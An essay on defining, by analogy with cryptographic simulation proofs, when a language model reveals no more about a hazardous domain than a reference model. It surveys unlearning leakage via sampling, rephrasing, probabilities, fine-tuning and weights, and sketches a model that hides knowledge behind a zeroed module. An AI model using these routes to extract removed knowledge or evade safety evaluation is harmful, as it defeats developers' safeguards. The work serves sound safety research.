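# Defining what a model reveals by comparison with a reference model

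## How cryptography defines learning nothing

Developers of large language models sometimes want a model to lack one body of knowledge, such as how to cultivate a dangerous pathogen, but keep the rest. They can leave the relevant documents out of training, train the model to refuse, or apply machine unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training documents (the forget set). Each method requires a definition of what it means for the resulting model to reveal nothing about the subject. One definition compares that model (the candidate model) with another that lacks the knowledge (the reference model). The candidate reveals nothing about the subject if whatever anyone obtains from it, they could also have obtained from the reference model. Cryptographers developed this form of definition in the 1980s for encrypted messages and mathematical proofs.

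An ordinary test cannot replace such a definition, because a refusal or a failed quiz only shows how the model responds to the questions the tester happened to ask. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) questioned unlearned models first by always taking the most probable next word fragment, as most benchmarks do, and then by drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities, as most deployed systems do. One question asked for the new number of a Polish bus route in a news article. Three unlearned models produced irrelevant text with the first method, but each gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 random samples.

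Rewording a question can have the same effect as repeating it. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, removed a set of invented facts from a Llama 3 model, working in English. The model then met a standard criterion for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi script. *ShadowBench* (2026) separates direct questions, which name the target, from tests of latent associations with it. In Qwen3-8B, one unlearning method cut the score for direct recall from 0.311 to 0.112, but accuracy on the associations fell only from 100 to 64.9 percent. In a Llama model, accuracy on the associations fell further, but the model's general abilities also collapsed.

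A tester might respond by covering every possible prompt. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) fix a set of prompts and an automatic judge of outputs, and require that no prompt leaks with more than a given probability. They prove that certifying this is co-NP-complete in general, even for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. No efficient general method therefore exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Testing only a sample of the prompts is unreliable. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and ran all 4,096 prompts of a small test set, which exposed a leak in 30 cases. A random selection of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41 percent of those cases.

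Covering every way of asking is only half of the problem, because a correct answer need not come from the forget set. The judge in Feng and Stiller's setting checks only the output, so it can count a secret as leaked even if the user typed it into the prompt. In the bus route example, the model that Reisizadeh and colleagues used as their retrained comparison also produced 669 in its worst sample. A workable definition also has to subtract what the questioner could have had anyway.

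### Semantic security

Encryption poses the same problem in a simpler setting. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, proposed a scheme in which an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and has the ciphertext (the scrambled message) cannot obtain any information about the original. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on this style of definition, explains that this idea is hard to write down because the adversary may already know something about the message, such as that it is in English. Even a perfect scheme would therefore fail a definition that required the adversary to be unable to state anything about the message.

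The solution is to compare two procedures. One of them, A, receives the ciphertext. The other, A′, does not. Both receive the length of the message m and some auxiliary information h(m), which stands for whatever has reached the adversary by other routes. Both try to compute some fact f(m) about the message. A scheme has semantic security if for every efficient A there is an efficient A′ such that

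Pr[A(ciphertext, length, h(m)) = f(m)] < Pr[A′(length, h(m)) = f(m)] + 1/p(n)

for every distribution of messages, every f and h of polynomially bounded length, every positive polynomial p, and every sufficiently large n. Here Pr means probability, and n is the security parameter, which one can think of as the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

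Suppose a general sends either "attack" or "defend", and everyone knows that the message is "attack" 70 percent of the time. Someone without the ciphertext can guess correctly 70 percent of the time. Semantic security requires that someone with the ciphertext can do hardly any better, and that the same holds for every other fact about the message.

The definition deliberately allows an encryption scheme to reveal the message's length. If the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", an observer can tell which one was sent from the length alone, but the scheme still counts as semantically secure because A′ has the length too. A definition of this kind provides no guarantee about information that the baseline already contains.

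We can show that a suitable A′ exists by building it from A. A′ generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, gives the resulting ciphertext to A, and outputs whatever A outputs. If A cannot tell an encryption of zeros from an encryption of the real message, it must succeed about as often with this ciphertext as with the real one. A′ is called a simulator because it reproduces what the adversary A achieves without access to the real ciphertext.

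This argument depends on an exact definition of "cannot tell". *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) describes it using a judge that receives a sample from one of two sources and answers 0 or 1. Later authors call the judge a distinguisher. Its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering 1 on a sample from each source. If the advantage is zero, the answer gives no information about which source the sample came from.

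Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage, meaning one smaller than 1/p(n) for every positive polynomial p once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not. Goldwasser and colleagues also define two stricter standards. Statistical indistinguishability allows the distinguisher unlimited computing time but a limited number of samples, and equality allows unlimited time and samples.

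These terms give a second definition of secure encryption, which requires that no efficient distinguisher can tell apart the ciphertexts of any two messages of equal length. This definition is equivalent to semantic security. If ciphertexts are indistinguishable, the simulator that encrypts zeros does almost as well as the adversary, whatever fact the adversary is after. Conversely, if some distinguisher could tell apart the encryptions of two messages, one could choose between the messages by a coin toss and let f be the outcome. The distinguisher would then guess f correctly more than half the time, which no procedure without the ciphertext could do.

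The equivalence is useful because the semantic version describes what people want from encryption, while the indistinguishability version is easier to prove and to attack, since it depends only on whether a single test can tell two sources apart.

### A zero-knowledge proof, step by step

A ciphertext is fixed, but people question a language model over many turns and choose each question based on the last answer. Zero-knowledge proofs cover this kind of interaction. Goldwasser and colleagues asked how a prover could convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, which Lindell works through in full, shows how to do this.

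A small example is a graph with four points, A, B, C and D, and five lines, one between every pair except A and D. The prover knows a way to color the points with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. In this coloring, A and D are red, B is green and C is blue. The prover wants to show that such a coloring exists without revealing it. Anyone could find one for four points, but for large graphs nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. One round goes as follows.

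1. The prover shuffles the colors at random. Say red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green, so that A and D are now blue, B is red and C is green. The prover seals the color of each point in an envelope and hands over all four envelopes.
2. The verifier picks one of the five lines at random, say the line from B to C.
3. The prover opens the envelopes for B and C, which contain red and green.
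4. The verifier checks that the colors differ. The prover then shuffles again and the next round begins.

If the prover has no valid coloring, at least one line has the same color at both ends, and the verifier has at least a one in five chance of finding such a line in each round. The protocol prescribes as many rounds as the number of points times the number of lines, which is 20 here. A cheating prover passes all of them with a probability of at most (4/5)^20, or about 1.2 percent, and this bound shrinks rapidly on larger graphs.

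In each round, the verifier sees two different colors, freshly shuffled. This suggests that it learns nothing about the coloring, but Lindell says that this intuition is not a proof. Proving it requires a simulator that produces the same record without knowing any coloring.

The simulator first guesses which line the verifier will choose, say B to C. It puts two different random colors in the envelopes for B and C, fills the other two with zeros, and presents all four to the verifier. If the verifier picks B to C, the simulator opens those two envelopes and keeps the round. Otherwise, it resets the verifier to its state at the start of the round and tries again with a new guess. The verifier cannot see the guess through the sealed envelopes, so a round takes five attempts on average. The simulator ends up with the same kind of record that a real round leaves: four envelopes, two of them open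 and showing different random colors.

The verifier could have run this simulator itself, so it could have computed from the graph alone anything it can compute after talking to the prover. The simulator does not help anyone cheat, because a real prover cannot rewind the verifier.

In software, a commitment scheme replaces the envelopes. It encodes a value so that others cannot read it and the sender cannot change it later. Such schemes hide the value only from efficient procedures. Lindell describes a verifier that could break the commitments, recognize the simulator's zeros and always ask for a line that the simulator had not prepared, so the simulator would never finish a round. The result therefore depends on the assumption that no efficient verifier can break the commitments.

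The first of three details of the general definition that carry over to language models is that it covers every efficient verifier, including those that ignore the rules. Goldwasser and colleagues show why this matters with a protocol about quadratic residues, the remainders left when square numbers are divided by some fixed number. The verifier sends numbers whose status it already knows, and the prover classifies them. A verifier that follows the protocol learns nothing, because it already knows the answers. But a verifier that sends 42 without knowing its status learns whether 42 is a quadratic residue, which nobody knew how to compute efficiently. A benchmark with a fixed list of questions tests only the case where the verifier follows the protocol.

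The definition also specifies the adversary's view, which is everything the adversary sees, including the verifier's own random choices. If the definition considers only a verifier that follows the protocol, leaving out these choices would let bad protocols pass. Suppose the verifier picks a secret number r, sends the prover the remainder of r² on division by n, and receives a random square root s of that remainder. A simulator can fake both messages by choosing s and squaring it. Factoring n is supposed to be hard, but a verifier that remembers r can combine it with s to find a factor at least half the time. A definition that covers every verifier rules out this protocol even if the view omits the random choices, because one such verifier sends its random choices as part of its last message, and the view includes the messages. Comparing only the text of a language model's answers would be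 a similar mistake when the adversary can also read the probabilities behind them.

Finally, the verifier receives an extra input, which represents whatever it knew or had seen before the conversation. Goldwasser and colleagues report that they could not prove without this input that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when the parties repeat it. For a language model, the extra input might be a textbook, a set of laboratory notes or the answers from an earlier session.

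### From the message length to a reference model

In both definitions, the simulator gets harmless information, which is the length of the message for encryption and the public statement for a proof. To apply the idea to a language model, one gives the simulator the reference model instead.

| | Encryption | Zero-knowledge proof | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary works with | The ciphertext | The conversation with the prover | The candidate model |
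| What the simulator works with | The message length | The public statement | The reference model |
| What should stay hidden | The message | The prover's secret, such as a coloring | What the candidate model holds about the domain beyond the reference |
| What both may know already | Facts from other sources | The extra input | Textbooks, notes, other tools |

If a simulator with access only to the reference model can match everything an adversary achieves with the candidate model, the candidate has added nothing. Correct answers that come from general chemistry, a lucky guess or the user's own prompt no longer count against the candidate, as long as the reference model produces them equally often.

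When the definition is applied to models, it loses cryptography's assurance that the reference is safe. A message's length plainly does not reveal the message (apart from cases like "yes" and "no"), and Lindell can say that the ideal world is secure by definition. A reference model is a large trained system, and somebody has to defend the assumption that it lacks the information in question. In unlearning research, the usual reference is a model retrained without the forget set. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) criticize this approach in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They note that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content on which nobody explicitly trained them. A candidate that matched such a model perfectly would reproduce the content too. They conclude that developers should directly guarantee limits on outputs. They are right that the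 comparison does not show the reference itself is safe, so the choice of reference is the most consequential part of the definition.

Negligible advantage has no direct counterpart for language models either, because it describes what happens as keys grow longer, and a language model has a fixed size. The definition for models therefore needs a numerical tolerance, which, unlike a negligible advantage, can add up to something significant over repeated samples. The standard bound on a distinguisher's advantage over q independent samples is q times its advantage on one. If the advantage is 0.001 per answer, the bound reaches 1 after 1,000 answers and no longer guarantees anything.

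Several fields already use similar definitions. Research on data deletion is the closest to cryptography in its methods. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field's definitions, including one that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under that definition, if Alice gives her record to a company and later has it deleted, both the company's internal state and everything other people see should look as if she had never given it.

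Chourasia and Shah's 2023 definition uses an explicit simulator that receives every record except the deleted one. Cohen and colleagues object that this fits badly with protecting the people whose records remain, since the simulator holds all of their data. Their own definition lets the attacker learn only what follows from the initial model and the deleted values. The two groups disagree about what the simulator should receive, and anyone who picks a reference model has to make the same choice.

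In unlearning, *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) models its definition on the security of encryption, with an adversary trying to tell an unlearned model from a control model. In copyright, near access-freeness (NAF) requires a generative model to stay within a set distance of a model trained without the protected work. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) compares a general model with a guide model trained only on a permitted subject, and discards answers that are far more likely under the general model than under the guide.

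Two papers on harmful information use related definitions, but neither compares a candidate model with a reference model that lacks a hazardous subject. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) limits how much more confident an adversary may become in forbidden conclusions, so its baseline is the adversary's prior belief. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies cryptography's comparison between a real and an ideal world to attacks on AI agents, with an ideal system that never receives the forbidden commands or secrets. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that states the definition directly for hazardous knowledge in language models. One may exist elsewhere, but until it is found, that use of the definition is best treated as an adaptation.

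The adaptation borrows the form of the cryptographic definitions but not their proofs. Lindell proves that an encryption scheme is secure by showing that any adversary who could outperform the simulator could also break a simpler component that cryptographers already trust, such as a generator of random-looking bits. Nobody has such a component for the weights of a language model. A developer who claims that a candidate matches its reference therefore has to support the claim in another way, either by how the model was built or by testing whether the two can be told apart.

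## Writing the definition for a language model

Suppose a developer removes everything about making a fictional toxin, Q, from a model, and claims that the result reveals nothing about Q beyond what a reference model reveals. To state this claim exactly, let C be the candidate model, R the reference model and z the auxiliary information, meaning whatever the adversary knows before it touches either model. A^C(z) is the final output of an adversary A that starts with z and works with C. S^R(z) is the final output of a simulator S that starts with the same z but works with R. The claim is that for every adversary A with budget b, there is a simulator S with budget b′ such that, for every z and every distinguisher D in an agreed set,

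|Pr[D(z, A^C(z)) = 1] − Pr[D(z, S^R(z)) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose someone gets a result from the candidate within budget b. The definition requires that someone with the same prior knowledge could have got a result from the reference within budget b′ that no agreed test can tell apart from the first with an advantage above ε. This wording adapts the definition of zero-knowledge.

The adversary here is a whole procedure, which may send thousands of prompts and combine the answers. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, models the user of a generative model the same way. The reason is that near access-freeness compares two models one prompt at a time, and Cohen proves that a model can satisfy it on every prompt and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set by sending many prompts.

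The auxiliary information matters just as much. Cohen describes a model with a hidden table that lists each training document under a short description of its ideas. Most prompts get ordinary answers, but a user who types one of the descriptions gets that document back word for word. A tester with no auxiliary information would probably never find the table. Likewise, a chemist whose notes on Q lack only the last step can ask a far more precise question than a tester without notes.

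Since S also receives z, the definition does not count information the adversary already had in z as revealed by the candidate. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which proposed near access-freeness, compares the prompt "print the following text", followed by a copyrighted work, to pasting the text into a word processor.

### What the adversary can see and do

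The definition must state what kind of access A has to C. A may see only the model's answers, or also the probabilities it assigns to them. A may be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on A's own documents), or may have its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Each stronger kind of access can reveal a difference that weaker kinds do not.

Suppose both models always print their most probable answer. When asked for the temperature of the last step in making Q, both print 40 °C, which is wrong. But C gives the correct value, 52 °C, a probability of 45 percent, while R gives it 1 percent. An adversary that sees only the answers cannot tell the models apart with this question, but one that sees the probabilities learns that 52 °C is a likely candidate.

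Fine-tuning can expose a difference between C and R that does not appear in their probabilities. Suppose C consists of R plus an extra module trained on documents about Q, and C multiplies the module's contribution by a number g, which is set to zero. C then gives the same answers and probabilities as R. But a few steps of training on harmless chemistry texts can move g away from zero, and the module then starts to affect C's answers. With R, the fine-tuning documents themselves would have to supply the knowledge about Q.

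An adversary who has the weights does not even need the module to be connected. A developer could take R and store the documents about Q in a part of the file that the model never uses. The answers would stay exactly the same, so any guarantee about them would still hold, but anyone with the file could read the documents. A guarantee about answers therefore does not limit what the weights reveal. Vyas and colleagues accept this consequence for their own definition, noting that a model's weights could encode the entire training set without violating copyright, as long as the model never generates outputs similar to the protected works. The same model would completely violate differential privacy, which requires that the trained model depend very little on any single training record.

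Cryptographers have proved that no general method can scramble every program's code so that it reveals no more than the program's answers do. For some programs, any working version of the code reveals facts that no efficient procedure could find by running the program on chosen inputs. A method might still exist for scrambling a particular model's weights in this way, but a developer would have to demonstrate one.

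*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* therefore defines its distinguishing game in two versions. In both, the adversary chooses the training data and the forget set, and receives the model from before unlearning. In one version it then gets the weights of the unlearned model and the control, and in the other it can only run those two models on inputs it chooses. Neither version covers an adversary that fine-tunes a model through a provider's service without seeing the weights, so a developer who offers such a service needs a third version.

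A definition for hazardous knowledge also has to leave out the original model, which these games provide. Providing it is harmless when the only task is to tell two other models apart. But if z contains a model that can explain how to make Q, both A and S can ask it, and the comparison between C and R no longer measures anything.

A guarantee against an adversary who has the weights also covers adversaries with less access, provided the budget is large enough to run and fine-tune the model, because anyone who has the weights can do both. A developer who publishes the weights needs this guarantee. A developer who only sells answers can make a weaker claim, but that claim stops being useful if someone steals the weights.

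The simulator's access to R is a separate choice. Giving S the weights of R when A sees only answers from C makes the claim easier to satisfy. This is reasonable if R is a public model that the adversary could have downloaded anyway.

### How much work the simulator may do

The traditional definition of zero-knowledge lets the simulator take any polynomial amount of time, even if the verifier it imitates is much faster. In *Precise Concurrent Zero Knowledge*, Pandey, Pass and colleagues point out that this only guarantees that efficient verifiers as a class learn nothing. A short conversation might still give a particular verifier something it would have needed far longer to compute alone.

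Cryptographers have proposed two stricter standards. Knowledge tightness relates the simulator's expected running time to the longest time the verifier could take. Precise zero-knowledge relates it to the time the verifier actually took. For example, a simulator might need at most 2t steps to reproduce a conversation in which the verifier took t steps. For protocols that stay secure when a verifier holds many conversations at once, the best earlier simulators could take on the order of t² steps, which is a trillion steps if the verifier takes a million. Pandey and colleagues reduce this to roughly t^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero.

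*Simulation in Quasi-polynomial Time* instead relaxes the limit by letting the simulator's running time grow faster than any polynomial. This makes it possible to build protocols without a trusted common setup.

Pandey and colleagues say that precision matters when the information is "semi-easy", and most hazardous knowledge probably fits that description. A competent chemist with a library could work out much of it eventually. A model mainly adds speed, so the ratio of b′ to b is central to the claim. If S may use 100 times as much of every resource as A, the claim only rules out the candidate saving the adversary more than a factor of 100. A task that takes four hours with the candidate could still take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, with the reference.

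It is better to state a separate factor for each resource, because the resources are not interchangeable. Suppose C gives the correct temperature in 10 percent of its answers and R in 0.1 percent. An adversary that queries C once succeeds 10 percent of the time. A simulator S that queries R 100 times gets at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. S then does nearly as well as the adversary, but only if it can recognize the correct answer, as it can with a password by trying it. If checking an answer takes a week in the laboratory, S has to pick one of its 100 answers almost at random, and its chance of success falls to about 0.1 percent.

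The definition needs to limit the documents used for fine-tuning as well as the computing time. If the simulator S may train R on papers about Q, it can restore exactly what R lacked. The claim would then show only that the candidate saves the adversary the trouble of collecting the papers and training on them. To avoid this, the definition can require S to take its training documents from z.

The simplest simulator is the adversary itself. Suppose no procedure within a certain budget can tell C from R with an advantage above ε. Take any adversary A and let S be the same program, connected to R instead of C. If some distinguisher D could tell A^C(z) from A^R(z) with an advantage above ε, then running A on an unknown model and passing the output to D would tell C from R, which contradicts the assumption. This only requires a budget large enough to run both A and D. Indistinguishable models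 therefore satisfy the definition with S = A.

For encryption, the reverse also holds, and *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries* (2026) proves both directions for a form of encryption without keys. For language models, the reverse fails if S may do more work than A, so a developer can't infer from the existence of a simulator that the models are alike. Suppose C can multiply ten-digit numbers and R cannot, but they are otherwise identical. An adversary can tell them apart with a single question, but S can imitate any adversary by running it, passing its questions on to R, and working out the multiplications itself. This satisfies the definition, as it should, because nobody needs a language model to multiply.

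### Simulators with the answer written in

As it stands, the definition has a serious flaw, because C passes even if it explains the method for making Q to everyone who asks and R produces only random letters. The method is one fixed piece of text, so some short program prints it. If an adversary gets the method from C, this program can serve as the simulator S. It ignores R, prints the text and matches the adversary perfectly. The definition only requires that S exist, so this program is enough for C to pass.

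Cryptographers know this problem from hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short string of fixed length n. A good hash function is collision resistant, meaning that people cannot find two texts with the same hash. But there are more texts of up to n bits than hashes, so two of them must share a hash, and there is a program that prints them. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, explains that the only obstacle is that people might be unable to write this program down. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* says that calling the hash function SHA512 collision resistant means that "no human being knows the algorithm".

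Cohen makes the equivalent point about copyright. As long as any copyrighted work exists, there is a user who always infringes, whatever the model does, because the user can have memorized the work. There are at least three ways to repair the definition.

**The definition can use the same adversary for both models**, requiring S = A instead of allowing any simulator. Cohen's clean-room definition does this with a user, who works with the real model and, hypothetically, with a model trained without the protected work. If A's code contains the method for Q, A will normally print it with either model, so the candidate gets no blame.

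This version is also the easiest to test, since nobody has to invent a simulator. However, it can be unfair to the candidate. An adversary may use its whole budget finding a strange phrasing that gets past C's refusals. R might respond to that phrasing with nonsense but answer correctly if asked the same question plainly. The comparison would then attribute to C something that R reveals as well.

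**The secret can be drawn at random after the simulator is fixed.** The simulator then can't contain the secret, because nobody has chosen it yet. Cryptographers usually handle hash functions this way. They define a large family of functions and use a random key to select one after the adversary is fixed.

The order in which a definition fixes its parts can have the same effect. According to Cohen and colleagues' survey of deletion definitions, Chourasia and Shah fix the simulator for a given adversary before fixing the dataset and the deleted record. Cohen also uses this order to define "tainted" training, the worst kind of failure in copyright protection. Training is tainted if a single user, fixed in advance, can copy from every possible dataset while knowing only the ideas of a work in it. Nobody can have memorized a work from every possible dataset, so the user cannot be at fault.

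Cohen shows why this works with a short argument. Suppose two documents express the same ideas so differently that no text is similar to both. One dataset contains only the first document and another contains only the second, but the user gets the same fixed model in both cases. The user then has no information about which document is in the dataset, and must fail at least half the time for one of the two.

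A developer could test a removal method by inventing a fact, such as a random 12-digit catalog number for Q, putting it into the training documents and then applying the method. A simulator fixed before the number was chosen would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing it. If the adversary can still get the number from C, the method has failed.

But the real method for making Q is not random. Rogaway raises this objection to keyed hash functions. The US standards institute NIST published a single function, SHA-1, and never said it had chosen that function at random from a family. The keyed definition therefore relies on a random choice that apparently never happened. Similarly, an experiment with catalog numbers tests whether a removal method works on isolated, arbitrary facts, but real chemistry appears in many documents and follows partly from general principles, so it may well be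 harder to remove.

**Exhibiting the simulator.** Rogaway's solution is to change what a theorem claims. The usual theorem is that if an effective attack on a protocol exists, so does an effective program that finds collisions. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, because such a program exists anyway. Rogaway instead proves that if you know an attack on the protocol, you also know a program that finds collisions, because the proof includes a method for building the program from the attack.

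One of Rogaway's examples is a digital signature scheme that hashes a message and then signs the hash. Suppose a program, the forger, can forge signatures. The collision finder runs the forger, signs the messages it requests, and lists their hashes. When the forger produces a signature on a new message, the collision finder checks whether that message's hash is on the list. If it is, the collision finder has found a collision. If not, the forger must have broken the underlying signature scheme, which contradicts a separate assumption. The collision finder takes only slightly longer than the forger.

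For language models, the equivalent is a written procedure that turns any adversary against C into a simulator that uses R, with a stated overhead. Anyone can read the simulator and check that it does not contain the method for Q. This part of the parallel holds, and it does not require treating the facts of chemistry as if they were random.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. Rogaway relies on nobody knowing a collision, but many people know how to make real toxins, and the developer removed documents that explain it. An author could easily write instructions for making one into a simulator, so the definition has to forbid any material about the domain that is not in z. Inspectors can enforce this by reading the code only if the simulator is a readable program. If S uses a second language model as a tool, the instructions may be in that model's weights, where inspectors will not find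 them.

Rogaway also proves that the construction works for every forger. A developer has no comparable theorem for a candidate and a reference model R unless they have already proved that the two are close. Without one, they can only show that a simulator matches the adversaries that testers tried. Exhibiting a simulator also does not establish that R lacks the hazardous knowledge, just as Rogaway's paper does not explain how to recognize a hash function that will resist attack.

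The repairs suit different purposes. Planted facts are useful for testing a removal method before anyone applies it to real documents. For a claim about a finished model, the most convincing evidence is probably an explicit simulator. The same-adversary comparison can serve as a first attempt at one. If A does as well with R as with C, no further simulator is needed. If it does worse, the developer can try to adapt A to R within the stated budget, and should publish the result.

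### Harmless differences between the models

Suppose the candidate C writes better poems than R. If an adversary A asks for a sonnet and prints it, a distinguisher can recognize the output as C's. C then fails if S has to be the same as A or has no way to improve R's verse, even though C reveals nothing about Q. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* notes that two models can be indistinguishable only if they are equally useful, since an adversary could otherwise tell them apart by the difference in quality.

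In that paper's experiments with image classifiers, most of the unlearning methods failed in a less obvious way. The distinguisher used a score that estimates whether an image was in the training set. It could identify the unlearned models because they had lower scores than models that had never seen the images.

For hazardous knowledge, the definition should therefore count only outputs about the domain, and only in one direction. Let J be a judge that answers 1 if an output contains a certain piece of knowledge about Q. The requirement becomes

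Pr[J(z, A^C(z)) = 1] ≤ Pr[J(z, S^R(z)) = 1] + ε

for every judge J in an agreed set. The candidate may write better poems, and it may be worse than the reference at chemistry. Near access-freeness is also one-sided, as it limits how much more likely an output may be under the candidate but not how much less likely. It covers every output, however, so a candidate that produces good poems far more often than its reference would violate it.

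The inequality has to apply to the adversary's final output, not the model's raw answers. Suppose C always answers a certain yes-or-no question about Q wrongly, while R guesses. A one-sided comparison of their answers would suggest that C reveals less than R, because C is never right. But an adversary that notices the pattern can reverse C's answer and be right every time. The definition covers this case because "every adversary" includes one that reverses answers.

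The definition should also use several judges. If the only judge looks for a complete working method, a candidate could reveal the ingredients and nine of the ten steps without failing. Semantic security avoids this problem by covering every fact about the message, and the definition should similarly include judges that look for individual steps.

Restricting the outputs does not fully solve the problem if S must equal A. An adversary could have the method for Q written into its code, ask the model for a sonnet, and print the method only if the sonnet is good. It would succeed with C and fail with R, although the models differ only in their poetry. The output is clearly about the domain, so every competent judge will count it. The same happens if the method is in z instead of the code.

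Cohen's positive result avoids this difficulty because it starts from differentially private training, which keeps the two models close in every respect, including their poems. If the candidate may differ from its reference in harmless ways, the definition must instead exclude adversaries that already have the answer. Choosing the secrets at random does this automatically. If the secrets are not random, the definition should limit z to material that does not contain the answer, and testers should apply the same rule to the code of both A and S.

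A model with random weights perfectly satisfies a one-sided definition. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* adds a usefulness condition to its definition to exclude an unlearning method that simply returns an untrained model. Developers who use the one-sided version need a similar condition, but they can state it separately from the security claim.

### Who decides what belongs to the domain

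All of this depends on a judgment of whether two works are substantially similar. Cohen treats that judgment as a function that comes from outside the theory, and never computes it. Readers may think of it as the opinion of a typical judge or jury. Cohen considers leaving the function open an advantage, because the theorems hold for any version of it, even one that counts only exact copies.

For the same reason, a valid proof can be useless in practice. With a judge that counts only exact copies, a candidate could paraphrase every removed document about Q and still pass. Courts decide what counts as copying and have precedents to work from, but no such institution decides whether a paragraph of chemistry brings someone closer to making a toxin. The developer will usually choose the judge, and benefits from a lenient one.

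Copyright judges also look for the wrong thing when the concern is hazardous knowledge, because the definition then has to protect ideas, and the wording hardly matters. Copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas but not the ideas themselves, so Vyas and colleagues explicitly allow a model to use the ideas it learned from protected works. Cohen often gives the user a work's ideas as auxiliary information.

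The most damaging error occurs when the judge cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one. For example, testers might collect 100 answers about Q from each model and find that 90 from each look like a proper laboratory method. Of those 90, 60 of C's would work but only 2 of R's. A judge without expert knowledge would count 90 for each model and find no difference. With such a judge, C looks safer when R is better at inventing plausible methods that don't work.

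A judge can also be too broad. If it counts any advanced organic chemistry as knowledge about Q, a candidate that is better at chemistry than the reference will fail even if it reveals no more about Q. Developers would then have an incentive to make the candidate worse at chemistry as a whole, or to pick a reference that is good at chemistry and may reveal more about Q.

A competent judge therefore needs the correct answers, so it holds the hazardous knowledge. The definition permits this, because J can have information that neither A nor S receives. In practice, only a few specialists with permission to handle the material can judge, or an automatic grader they have built and checked. They should fix their criteria before they see any outputs, and grade without knowing which model an output came from. They also need the adversary's assembled result, since ten answers may each look like ordinary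 chemistry but reveal the method when combined.

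## Using a model trained without the domain's data as the reference

The definition does not yet specify where the reference model R comes from. The most direct choice is a domain-ablated model, trained the same way as the original but without the documents about one domain. If the two training runs match in every other respect, any systematic difference between the resulting models comes from those documents. Using this model is also the most expensive choice because it requires another training run, and the developer has to decide which documents to leave out.

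Research on data deletion has relied on this comparison for years. When people ask a company to delete their records, the company may already have trained a model on those records, and erasing them does not change the model. Several definitions therefore compare the company's position after deletion with the position it would be in if it had never received the records.

### Definitions based on retraining

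Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, state the comparison for the model itself. Let Train be a training procedure that involves some randomness, so it can produce different models from the same data. Let Remove be a procedure that takes the trained model and tries to eliminate the influence of one record x. Remove achieves ε-certified removal if

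e^−ε ≤ Pr[Remove(Train(data), data, x) is in T] / Pr[Train(data without x) is in T] ≤ e^ε

for every dataset, every record x in it and every set T of possible models.

The set T can stand for any property of the weights. Suppose 10 percent of the models retrained without x have some property. With ε = 0.1, Remove must produce a model with that property between about 9 and 11 percent of the time, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. This ε limits a ratio of probabilities, while the ε in the definition for language models limited a difference. At ε = 0.1, the ratio limit keeps the advantage of a distinguisher that receives one model below about 0.05, however much computing time it has. A looser version of certified removal adds a small constant δ, which roughly limits the probability that the ratio limit fails.

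The inequality applies to the weights, so it covers everything an adversary could do with them, including fine-tuning. The simulator can be the same adversary, given a retrained model instead.

Few methods meet this standard. Retraining from scratch does, with ε = 0. Differentially private training does too, and Remove can then return the model unchanged, since no single record had much influence on it. But Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy. The guarantee also weakens when many records are removed at once. By a standard property of differential privacy, a limit of ε = 0.1 for one document becomes ε = 1,000 for 10,000 documents, which gives effectively no protection.

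Guo and colleagues' method works for linear models such as logistic regression. To remove a record, it makes one correction that moves the weights close to what retraining without the record would produce, and it masks the remaining error with random noise added during the original training. The noise is necessary because weights that are close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a record was in the data. In one of their examples, each record affects only its own weight, so retraining without a record leaves its weight at exactly zero. If a removal method leaves that weight at 0.001, anyone who reads it can tell that the record was in the data.

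The correction requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, which is about 5 × 10^19 entries for a language model with 7 billion weights. The proof also holds only if the training loss is convex, and a language model's is not. Of these methods, only retraining clearly works for a whole domain in a language model.

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion for a whole company. The definition compares a real world, in which a person sends data to the company and later has it deleted, with an ideal world, in which the person sends nothing. It requires the company's memory and everything that others have seen to have almost the same distribution in both worlds.

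Meeting this definition takes more than erasing a file. If a server stores files next to each other, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal its size. The company must also delete whatever it computed from the data, and it must not have shared the data, because nobody else would have received it in the ideal world. The definition assumes that the company is honest. Garg and colleagues point out that a company cannot in general prove that it deleted something, since it could have kept a secret copy. A developer who claims to have left documents out of training faces the same difficulty.

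If we apply this definition to hazardous knowledge, a developer who once released a model trained on the domain's documents would fail it permanently, even if all later models were trained without those documents. This is stricter than most developers need, but the earlier model does create a real problem, because text it generated may end up in the reference model's training data and bring back some of what the removed documents contained.

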